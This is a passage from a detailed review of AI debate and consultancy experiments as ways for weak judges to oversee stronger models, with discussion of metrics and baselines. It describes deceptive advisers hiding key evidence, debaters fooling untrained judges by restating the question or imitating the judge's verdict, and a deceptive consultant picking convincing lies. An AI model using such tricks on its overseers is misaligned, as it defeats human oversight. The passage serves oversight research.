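The change of comparison matters at least as much. Parrish and colleagues tested only whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations from both sides. In the 2023 experiment, no judge saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Two opponents may find better evidence than one adviser, as Michael and colleagues found, while their arguments add little to that evidence, as the 2022 results suggest. In *The Cool War*, for example, the honest debater pointed out that the invoice came after the arms sale, but the judge's screen also listed the quotations in story order, so the judge might have worked this out without the argument. The two sets of results would then be compatible, and the apparent reversal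 would come largely from the change of comparison.

### The argument on LessWrong

In November 2023, habryka shared the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, in a post titled *Debate helps supervise human experts*. habryka was puzzled that dishonest consultants had succeeded only 40% of the time, since a consultant who refused to answer anything should win half the time by leaving the judge to guess. Julian Michael, the paper's first author, explained that judges knew which answer the consultant had to defend, so silence would have revealed the lie.

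Another commenter objected to the paper's description of debate as "promising". The commenter considered the result in effect negative and thought academic incentives would have led to a positive framing whatever the data showed. The commenter noted that the error bars were wide and that only two of the four conditions differed significantly from each other, with a p-value of 0.04 that may not have been corrected for multiple comparisons. The commenter said even someone sceptical of debate would have expected a larger effect, and cited *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, a post about how confounders, or uncontrolled differences between conditions, distort experiments.

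The charge about incentives is weak, because members of the same group had published two null results the year before. Michael made this point too, and said he sincerely regarded the new result as positive. He confirmed that they had not corrected for multiple comparisons, but said the comparison they had expected in advance to matter was the one between human debate and human consultancy.

Michael also gave reasons why an experiment like this could miss a real benefit. A single human debate took about two person-hours, plus the work of training and motivating the participants. The stories took only about half an hour to read, so the debaters' advantage was small, and each new question needed a judge who had not learned about the story in an earlier session. A persistent judge could also learn a lot from a consultant, so consultancy was a fairly strong baseline.

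These reasons explain why the sample was small, but they don't make its result more certain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points, the researchers would have needed about 250 debates and 250 consultancies, or about a thousand person-hours at two hours each. The commenter was right that the headline difference is fragile, but wrong to treat it as a negative result. The best estimate is still a gain of ten points, and the data are compatible with a gain twice as large or with almost none.

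A second author replied that more careful judges could probably raise accuracy in debates to at least 90%. That author and Michael had judged 36 human debates between them without a mistake. They had also helped to design the experiment, and Michael noted that both had done less well in the other conditions. Their record shows what very committed judges can achieve on these questions, but an organisation may not get the same accuracy from people it hires to judge thousands of debates.

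### People as stand-ins for AI

Michael and colleagues used human debaters as a proxy for future AI systems because they wanted the best debaters available. The experiment is therefore good evidence that practised people can help a judge who cannot see the text, and that an honest opponent can expose evidence a lone adviser would hide. Michael later stressed that it covered only one domain.

The debaters had more information than the judges, not more skill, so a judge who saw the right passage could usually understand it. This may be why Michael and colleagues saw few of the obfuscated arguments that had been a problem in OpenAI's physics debates, where neither side could find the faulty step. Quotations may help less in a dispute about a scientific pattern, where the answer may depend on thousands of observations or on a skill that an expert can't put into words. The judges also had no opinion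 about the stories beforehand, so the results don't show whether they would have listened as well to arguments against something they already believed, such as a political view.

Even on these stories, the dishonest debaters may have missed their best strategies. Researchers can search the transcripts for evidence that the honest side overlooked, but it is much harder to think of a lie that nobody told and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Michael and colleagues therefore wanted to train AI debaters, which could play far more games than students and so have many more chances to find such lies.

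## Language models debating about a text the judge cannot read

When the debaters are language models, an experimenter can make the same model more or less persuasive and see how this affects the judge. Three teams did this with QuALITY texts in 2023 and 2024. Their accuracy figures are for models such as Claude 2, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3, which are now far behind the best systems.

### Single speeches and a trained judge

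Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, wanted to know whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single speech without seeing the other's, so debaters could answer objections they anticipated but could not reply to each other.

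Software compared each quotation with the text and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones. The check was strict enough to reject quotations with harmless copying errors. One debate was about where a man called Dan had taken his companion in a flying machine. The right answer was a prison and the wrong one was a time machine factory. The honest debater's best evidence was a passage in which the machine passes through a barred door, but the software marked it as unverified. The other debater's quotations, including one about a company called "Time, Incorporated", all passed.

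Radhakrishnan trained the debater by reinforcement learning. One model wrote both speeches, and the judge's preference for one answer over the other served as a reward for the winning speech and an equal penalty for the losing one. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, learned at the same time from the correct answers to 1,586 questions. Radhakrishnan then tested both on 500 other questions. In some of the tests, the debater also used best-of-N, writing up to 16 speeches and submitting the one the judge found most convincing.

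Reinforcement learning and best-of-N each made the debater win more often, and combining them worked better than either alone. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the speeches, stayed at about 67%. The speeches therefore raised accuracy by about six percentage points before the judge's training and eleven after it. The second judge may have done better than chance partly because some of the texts were magazine articles about real subjects, such as presidents' affairs, which general knowledge can help answer questions about.

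Most of this improvement came from the judge. Radhakrishnan found no clear evidence that stronger debaters made the same judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not capable enough yet, but winning more debates also did not always mean arguing better. In early runs with an untrained judge, the debater learned to open its case for the wrong answer by granting that the right one might look correct "at first glance", which swayed the judge. This was an early, mild case of judge exploitation, and training the judge alongside the debater removed it.

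### How to make a debater more persuasive

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy that Radhakrishnan had looked for. For their main debaters, they compared existing models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1, without training them further. They used extra computation to improve each model's arguments.

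Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters could see the earlier rounds and wrote up to 150 words at the same time. Consultants could write 300 words per round, so both protocols gave the judge at most 900 words from the models. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY and were about science-fiction stories. As in Radhakrishnan's experiment, software checked the quotations, this time ignoring differences in punctuation and capitalization.

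The debaters received almost identical prompts, and neither prompt revealed which answer was wrong. This mattered because models with safety training often conceded when they had to defend something false. If the dishonest debater always conceded, the judge would always be right, but the experiment would not test how well debate works against a debater that keeps arguing for the wrong answer.

To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 32 versions of a speech. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, read each version beside the stock reply "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong" and kept the version that made it most confident in the debater's answer. The researchers also had a model with access to the story criticise a draft, which the debater then rewrote. This helped, but less than choosing among many drafts, and GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving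 beyond 16 drafts.

Khan and colleagues selected for persuasiveness, which they measured by win rate, the share of questions on which the judge chose a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides. The selection didn't use the answer key, so a developer could use the same method on questions whose answers nobody knows.

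Twenty debaters, each a different combination of model and selection method, competed in a tournament. Khan and colleagues converted their win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A debater rated E₁ has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)) against one rated E₂. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts was rated 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts was rated −60, which gives GPT-4-Turbo an expected win rate of 76% against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

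### Accuracy with model and human judges

With GPT-4-Turbo choosing among 16 drafts, debate produced the most accurate verdicts of any protocol in which the judge could not read the story.

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% or more |

For GPT-4-Turbo, debate closed about three-fifths of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the story. The same model was both debater and judge, so the judge's only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. Khan and colleagues did not test people who had access to the story, so the last figure is their estimate, based on how accurately Pang and colleagues' readers answered hard questions.

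Khan and colleagues recruited the human judges through Pareto, an annotation company. They trained 30 people and kept 21, choosing them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without checking whether the verdicts were right. The final test consisted of 953 judgments on 47 questions. The 60% accuracy for people who saw no arguments came from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same questions.

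Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Khan and colleagues found an advantage in every batch of questions on which they tested both methods, including their first trial, in which GPT-4 submitted its first draft. Selecting persuasive speeches therefore cannot fully explain the different results, and the prompts and judges also differed.

Human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters between rounds or only read the finished transcript. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The result also weakens one of Michael and colleagues' explanations for their own success. When GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions instead, model judges became slightly less accurate.

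Judges could also tell fairly well which of their verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts from ordinary debates in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. Combining six people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as much as 98%. An organisation could use the first method if it can leave some questions undecided, or the second if it can pay several judges for each question.

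The model judges were biased toward longer arguments, which is one reason for the strict word limits. Their verdicts also sometimes changed when the two answers swapped places, so Khan and colleagues had them judge every debate in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo was a more accurate judge than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo with debaters of every strength. On the small set of questions that people also judged, debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had no clear effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo. On a larger set of 400 questions, each model judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or by guessing.

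### Opposite trends, and a ceiling on consultancy

After the tournament, Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge chose the right answer. More persuasive debaters were better at defending both right and wrong answers, but their advantage was greater when the answer was right. The trend also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although the debaters' drafts had been chosen to match GPT-4-Turbo's preferences.

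In a smaller test, human judges were also less accurate after debates between copies of Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo than after debates between GPT-4 models. But the results for Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were very similar, even though model judges had given the two very different ratings. People and models evidently find different things persuasive, so ranking debaters with a model judge may give the wrong order for human judges.

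In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Choosing among drafts helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending true answers, so they had more room to improve at defending false ones.

Part of this decline follows from how they measured it. A consultant's win rate is the share of sessions in which the judge agrees with it, and the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of them. Suppose the judge agrees 90% of the time. Even if it accepts every right answer, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. At 70% agreement, the limit is 80%. Once consultants win most of their sessions, further gains in win rate lower the best accuracy a judge can reach. Debate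 has no such limit, because debaters swap sides and a judge that is always right gives each of them half the wins.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, accepted the strongest consultants' answers more than 90% of the time. The 54% in the table therefore reflects the judge's readiness to agree as well as a weak protocol. Human judges were less trusting of consultants and did much better with them.

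The rising trend for debate is the more important result. But one of the authors later pointed out that they had tested it only on QuALITY, and hoped someone would try to replicate it on other datasets. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, who wrote the self-play paper, thought the trend was unclear among the strongest debaters, which were at GPT-4 level.

### Training debaters over two turns

Arnesen and colleagues trained the debating model itself, whereas selecting the best of 16 drafts changes only what the model submits. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, whose context another company had extended so that it could read a whole story. They first trained it to imitate transcripts from the students in Michael and colleagues' study and the GPT-4 debaters in Khan and colleagues' study.

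Arnesen and colleagues then used a version of direct preference optimisation, a training method that compares two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. They played out the rest of the debate from each speech and scored the speech by how confident the judge was in that side at the end. A two-turn debate gave three comparisons per side, one between the opening speeches and two between replies, one for each opening.

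The standard method records only which speech was better, but Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. They set the target probability of preferring the first speech at 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second speeches. If the first speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the second 50%, the target is about 80%. A slightly better speech therefore has only a slight effect on training.

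The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts. The ordinary model was overconfident and agreed 72% of the time with consultants that had not yet been trained for the role. The retrained judge's confidence matched its accuracy much better, and it no longer favoured consultants. Retraining the judge made consultancy a harder baseline for debate to beat.

By the end of training, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by about four percentage points, and Arnesen and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶ for this gain. A four-point gain on 433 questions could not produce a value that small with one debate per question, so the test presumably pools repeated debates. The result is strong evidence of a gain on these questions, but weaker evidence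 of how large the gain would be on others.

Training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge accepted their answers 36% of the time at first and about half the time at the end, but its accuracy did not change. GPT-4-Turbo, by contrast, became less accurate in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Because the judge agreed with consultants only half the time, the ceiling on consultancy no longer mattered.

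### Two consultants who never meet

In consultancy, unlike in debate, the judge hears only one side and nobody replies. To separate the effects of these two differences, Arnesen and colleagues added two baselines that use the same trained consultant. In ensembled consultancy, the consultant argues for each answer in a separate session, and the experimenter averages the judge's two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both sets of speeches together, but the consultant writes each set without seeing the other.

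| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both sides, separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides, together | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides, together, with replies | 77% |

These figures are averages over debaters and consultants at different stages of training. Seven of the nine points that separate debate from single consultancy appear even when neither side has read anything the other wrote. The remaining two may not come from replies either, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had trained alone, so their speeches could differ even without replies. One-turn and two-turn debates were also equally accurate in this study, which suggests that replies added little.

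An earlier stage of the project had produced even less evidence that having an opponent helps. The team had used older models, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, and allowed only one speech per side. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. But double consultancy showed nearly the same trend, and its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from debate's (p = 0.38). Without this baseline, the team would have attributed to debate a gain that two independent advisers could also provide.

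This did not surprise the team, because a debate with one speech per side looks just like double consultancy to the judge, and only the speakers' training differs. They expected the benefit of having an opponent to appear in longer exchanges. In the two-turn experiment, debate improved with training while double consultancy did not, but the base model had also changed, so the extra turn may not be the reason.

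The same early work showed that an untrained judge was easy to fool. When the dishonest debater began and ended its speech by restating the question with its own answer, GPT-4-Turbo's error rate as judge rose by ten percentage points. Ending the speech with a line that imitated the judge's verdict had as large an effect. Retraining the judge on human verdicts removed the effect of the tricks that the team retested. Debate alone does not fix these weaknesses, so some of the gains in these experiments depend on fixing the judge.

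### Fetching evidence or exposing lies

There are two main explanations for why debate helps a judge who cannot read the story. Debaters may just supply evidence that the judge lacks, in which case quotations from both sides should provide most of the benefit. Or debaters may expose each other's false claims, as Irving and colleagues hoped, in which case letting them reply to each other should help and accuracy should rise over several rounds.

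Khan and colleagues ran the most direct test of the first explanation, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater, consultant and judge. They compared transcripts that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because a model defending the wrong answer could invent any claim. It was most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such transcripts more natural to read.

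Parrish and colleagues had seen the same pattern with people in 2022, when quotations raised accuracy and adding arguments brought no clear further gain. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the quotations-only test with human judges, but 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. When human judges reached the wrong verdict in a debate, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which contributed to 67% of these errors. Often the honest debater never quoted a passage in the story that would have settled the question.

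Training also led debaters to use more evidence. Arnesen and colleagues found that their fully trained debater quoted 96% more words than the version that had only imitated transcripts. The trained consultant used fewer quotations than before, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

The evidence that replies help is weaker. Extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate in Khan and colleagues' debates. Their accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became markedly worse after the second. Two other results suggest that replies may help. GPT-4-Turbo rated the dishonest side's drafts as less convincing in later rounds and the honest side's as more convincing. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to answer the opponent properly, so a better reply might have changed the verdict.

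Replies may also have mattered little because these models were bad at them. In one of Arnesen and colleagues' debates, the models argued over whether a family in a story was travelling through space to colonise new planets as missionaries or to make money. One debater quoted a relative's hope of building a community, and the other quoted a grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. In the second turn, each accused the other of misinterpreting a quotation. A judge who can't read the story can hardly tell which accusation is fair. A useful reply would have to quote the lines around the disputed passage, or explain why the passage could not mean what the opponent claimed.

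An opponent can help the judge even without rebutting the other speaker. Dishonest consultants hid key evidence in Khan and colleagues' experiment, as they had in Michael and colleagues', and this contributed to 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy. Double consultancy adds a speaker with a reason to quote that evidence, which may be why it does nearly as well as debate. Training models against an opponent may also help. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced their judge with GPT-4o, which had not taken part in the training, its preferences among debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned more tricks specific to the original judge.

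On balance, these experiments support the first explanation much better than the second. They show that two models with opposing aims can find useful passages for a judge who cannot read the text, but they offer little evidence that the models refute each other's claims in a way the judge can use. If the first explanation is right, debate should help much less when the judge already has all the information.

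Khan and colleagues had seen signs of this before they settled on QuALITY. They had GPT-4 debate questions from ten standard benchmarks and judge the debates, with nothing hidden from the judge. Its verdicts were less accurate than its answers with ordinary prompting on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Claude 2, acting as judge, also gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. On harder science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case.

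One author later described these trials as a few weeks' work and weak evidence against debate, since the models of the time were either too poor at judging or too close in ability to the debaters. As a better test, the author proposed having GPT-4 judge debates between next-generation models, with nothing hidden, on tasks where the newer models were much more accurate. If GPT-4 did no better than it did alone, the author would count that against debate.

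## How the comparison and the score affect the result

Whether debate helps a judge depends on what the judge would have had instead. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate beat consultancy by a wide margin, but the consultants had to defend the answer they were assigned. If they had chosen which answer to defend, the result could have been different, even with a judge who behaved the same way.

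### An invented example

A judge who accepts 90% of a consultant's answers, whether they are right or wrong, would be accurate 50% of the time if the experimenter assigned the consultant the wrong answer in half the cases (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). If the consultant instead chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy would be 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If the same judge scored 70% after debates, debate would beat assigned-side consultancy by 20 points and lose to open consultancy by 4.

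The judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones in open consultancy. The extra 24 points come entirely from the consultant being right more often. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would score even higher, at 80%.

Real models are often accurate enough that such blind trust is hard to beat. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of questions about a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

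Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, compared the accuracy of people who could question an AI model with the accuracy of always accepting the model's initial answers. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answers, which the researchers had collected beforehand, were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. After questioning the model, people were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model's 75%.

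Even when people using a model score higher than the model alone, that doesn't prove they can catch its mistakes. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that some of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy can't improve on the model's answers once the model knows everything its supervisor knows.

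### The case for letting the adviser choose

Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* (2024) that researchers should replace assigned-side consultancy with open consultancy, and check that debate improves on it. In open consultancy, the consultant picks an answer and justifies it, and training rewards the consultant according to how likely the judge thinks that answer is to be right. After training, the developer uses the answer the consultant picks.

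Roger argues that the reward limits what even a deceptive model can get away with in open consultancy, where it chooses which answer to defend. Let c_c be how convincing the model can make the correct answer, and c_i how convincing it can make the incorrect one. If c_c > c_i, the model earns more by choosing the correct answer, whatever its other aims. Assigned-side consultancy also needs c_c > c_i, and the judge must know how convincing a correct answer should sound, because nobody argues the other side. If both answers are equally convincing, a deceptive open consultant can get every question wrong, while assigned-side consultancy still gets half of them right. Roger replies that a developer who knew the two answers to a question were equally convincing could toss a coin instead.

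Roger also describes cases in which open consultancy would beat debate. Suppose the judge's reactions are noisy, so that c_c varies around a mean of ε and c_i around −ε, both with standard deviation σ. Debate gives the right answer only when c_c is higher than c_i, which happens about 56% of the time if ε is a tenth of σ. An open consultant who can't predict the noise does best by always picking the correct answer, so open consultancy is right every time. The calculation assumes that hearing the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either is, which Roger admits is somewhat unrealistic.

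Another case is a mathematical claim that only a long calculation can settle. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation openly, since half the time it would prove the opponent right. An open consultant can finish the calculation and then choose which answer to argue for.

Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both debate and assigned-side consultancy on QuALITY if the consultant were trained with reinforcement learning to be convincing. Later experiments on open consultancy have tested a weaker version. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues trained the consultant. Kenton and colleagues reused the assigned-side sessions in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have given anyway, and scored the judge's verdict instead of the consultant's choice. Recchia and colleagues note that even an untrained consultant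 is a hard baseline to beat reliably.

### The case for a deceptive adviser

Michael and colleagues assigned the sides to model the worst case, an adviser who is trying to mislead. Testing judges with a present-day model that is right 80% of the time gives little evidence of how they would cope with a future model that lies when it benefits from lying. Because the split is even, judges also start from the same odds in debate and consultancy.

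In a comment on Roger's post, a researcher from one of the teams that had used assigned sides said that open consultancy was a good baseline but should be compared with "open" debate, in which the model also chooses its answer. This is fair because, in the invented example, open consultancy benefits from a model that is right 80% of the time, while in debate the judge initially has no reason to prefer either of the two answers.

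Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiment with persuasive debaters, objected to Roger's premise, arguing that how convincing an argument is depends on the judge and the protocol. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational and, on another occasion, one that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge sees both arguments and can accept only one. It may therefore be harder to lie convincingly in debate but not in consultancy. When a lie is more convincing than the truth, a deceptive open consultant will always choose it.

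The evidence they had did not settle this. Roger pointed out that in Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo accepted consultants' answers more often when they were right, even after selection had made the consultants more persuasive. The difference shrank with stronger selection, but Roger expected it to grow if measured on a logarithmic scale, which would suit a training reward better. Testing this would require training a consultant to convince a particular judge and then checking which answers the consultant picks.

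Assigned sides are not a very realistic model of deception either. An experimenter assigns wrong answers at random, whereas a deceptive model would lie on questions where the judge is least likely to notice. Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant chose them than when they were assigned, probably because models make their own mistakes on harder questions. Assigned-side consultancy may therefore make lies more common than they are in practice, but also easier to catch.

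### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score very well on accuracy, although it involves no oversight. They also consider assigned-side consultancy a weak baseline, since beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

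They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is

ASD = log p_⊤ − log p_⊥

where p_⊤ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p_⊥ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. They need not add up to one, because they come from separate runs. OpenTrust scores zero, since the judge believes the model completely both times. The judge in the invented example would also score zero if 90% were the probability given to every answer a consultant defends, however often the consultant was right.

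When two identical debaters speak at the same time, both runs produce the same transcript. The two probabilities then add up to one, so the ASD measures how strongly the judge favours the right answer. Experiments that report accuracy therefore measure much the same thing as the ASD for debate, but not for consultancy.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The models that argued were two versions of Claude 3.5, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. To avoid infinite scores, they replaced the logarithms with a formula that simplifies to 2(p_⊤ − p_⊥), so scores can range from −2 to 2.

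| Protocol | Average ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, and adding turns or having the debaters speak in sequence made no significant difference. It beat consultancy by a very large margin, but it raised the average probability given to the right answer by only three to five percentage points over the judge alone. With 100 easy problems and a single judge, this is modest support for debate.

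The low scores for consultancy are harder to interpret. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute them to the conversation between judge and consultant, which they think lets the consultant manipulate the judge. Their evidence is that a single argument without questions did much better. But they also gave consultants a different prompt from the one used in debates and in the single-argument protocol. They told consultants that convincing the judge was their sole goal and that it did not matter whether their answer or arguments were correct.

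The ASD also has limits. It depends on models being able to play both honest and deceptive roles when told to, and because it is an average, it can hide the rare lie that does serious damage. It estimates what training would encourage, so a developer who needs correct labels today also needs to know how often the model is right.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

When a model chooses its own answers, right and wrong answers are rarely equally common, which makes accuracy misleading. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the strongest model on the programming problems solved about 74% of them on its own. A judge that approved all of its solutions would be about 74% accurate without checking anything. The paper therefore reports macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers.

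For correct answers, precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct answers that receive that verdict. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of this F1 and the equivalent F1 for incorrect answers. The judge who approves everything never identifies an incorrect answer, so the second F1 is 0 and the macro-F1 is only about 0.42.

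But macro-F1 can also mislead. Suppose two judges guess at random on 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1, correct answers | F1, incorrect answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "correct" half the time | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Says "correct" 90% of the time | 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

One judge that knows nothing can score ten points higher on macro-F1 than another that knows nothing, because its guesses are more balanced. Consultancy tends to make judges agree with the consultant, so debate could raise macro-F1 just by making them agree less often. This does not seem to be the main explanation for the paper's results. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers but rejected right ones about as often as before. If they had only become more willing to say "incorrect", they would have rejected more right answers too.

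A simple check is to subtract the share of wrong answers a judge accepts from the share of right answers it accepts. The result, known as Youden's J, is zero for both guessers and doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers. The simplified formula for the ASD has the same form but uses probabilities instead of verdicts.

### Extra computation and the judge's instructions

Debate also uses far more computation than asking the judge directly. When Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote 16 drafts of every speech, a three-round debate took 96 drafts. Consultancy took 48 drafts of twice the length, so it used roughly as much computation as debate, but the judge answering alone had no comparable amount. Huang and colleagues (2023), cited by Kenton and colleagues, give some reason for caution. They found that when models discussed reasoning problems to improve their own answers, they did no better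 than a majority vote over the same number of responses. That kind of discussion has no separate judge, so the finding doesn't apply directly to debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a preliminary test of whether a second consultant would help as much as a critic. Two consultants independently solved each programming problem and defended their own solutions. With the stronger pair of models, macro-F1 was 0.70 with one consultant, 0.72 with two, and 0.83 with debate. The difference between one and two consultants could easily be due to chance. With a weaker pair, the second consultant lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.64, but debate had not helped that pair either.

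This is compatible with the self-play experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, in which two consultants arguing separately gave most of the benefit of debate. Those consultants defended opposite answers, so the judge always read a case against each one. Two consultants who solve the same problem may reach the same wrong solution, and neither has any reason to criticise the other's.

The judge's instructions can weaken a baseline too. The original prompt for the programming problems told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example independently. Without a critic, the smaller judge often rejected correct solutions. A simpler prompt raised macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 but barely changed it in debate, cutting debate's advantage from 14 points to about seven. The paper treats the smaller figure as more reliable for that pair. But for a judge from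 another model family, the simpler prompt lowered scores in both debate and consultancy, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

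## Tasks in which the judge sees the whole question

Hidden-text experiments test whether debate helps a judge who lacks information, but a future supervisor may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow an AI system's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had two further reasons to look beyond these experiments. Extra rounds of debate didn't help in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which suggested that debaters gained nothing by pointing out each other's mistakes. Much of the benefit also seemed to come from software that confirms quotations, which supervisors of superhuman systems may not have. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate both on hidden-text tasks and on tasks in which the judge sees the whole question.

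### Nine tasks and four judges

| What the judge sees | Task | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question and quotations only | QuALITY | Long stories |
| Question and quotations only | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
| Question and quotations only | GPQA with explanations | Very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation that only the debaters can read |
| Everything, in text | GPQA | The same kind of science questions, without the explanation |
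| Everything, in text | MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects |
| Everything, in text | GSM8K | School mathematics, with two short programs as the candidate answers |
| Everything, in text | PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles |
| Everything, in text | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions |
| Everything, with images | MMMU | College-level questions about pictures and diagrams |

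A PrOntoQA puzzle lists facts and rules, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a conclusion, such as "Fae is not herbivorous", follows from them. The two candidate answers are chains of reasoning. The researchers made the false one by negating statements in the true one, so a judge could find the right answer by checking each step against the list.

Kenton and colleagues reduced every question to a choice between one right and one wrong answer, and used 128 questions from each task. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the debaters and consultants in the main experiment. The judges, from roughly weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (about equally good), and Gemini Pro 1.5. All these models are now long out of date. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images.

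Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the two debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each, and Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the most persuasive of four drafts. In consultancy, the judge questioned a consultant who defended the right answer in one session and the wrong answer in another. The study took about five million calls to the models.

### Results by type of task

Debate beat assigned-side consultancy in all three groups of tasks. Previously, only experiments with QuALITY had shown this for language models. The evidence is weakest for the image questions, where Kenton and colleagues call the gap significant in their main text but note in an appendix that the p-value was not low.

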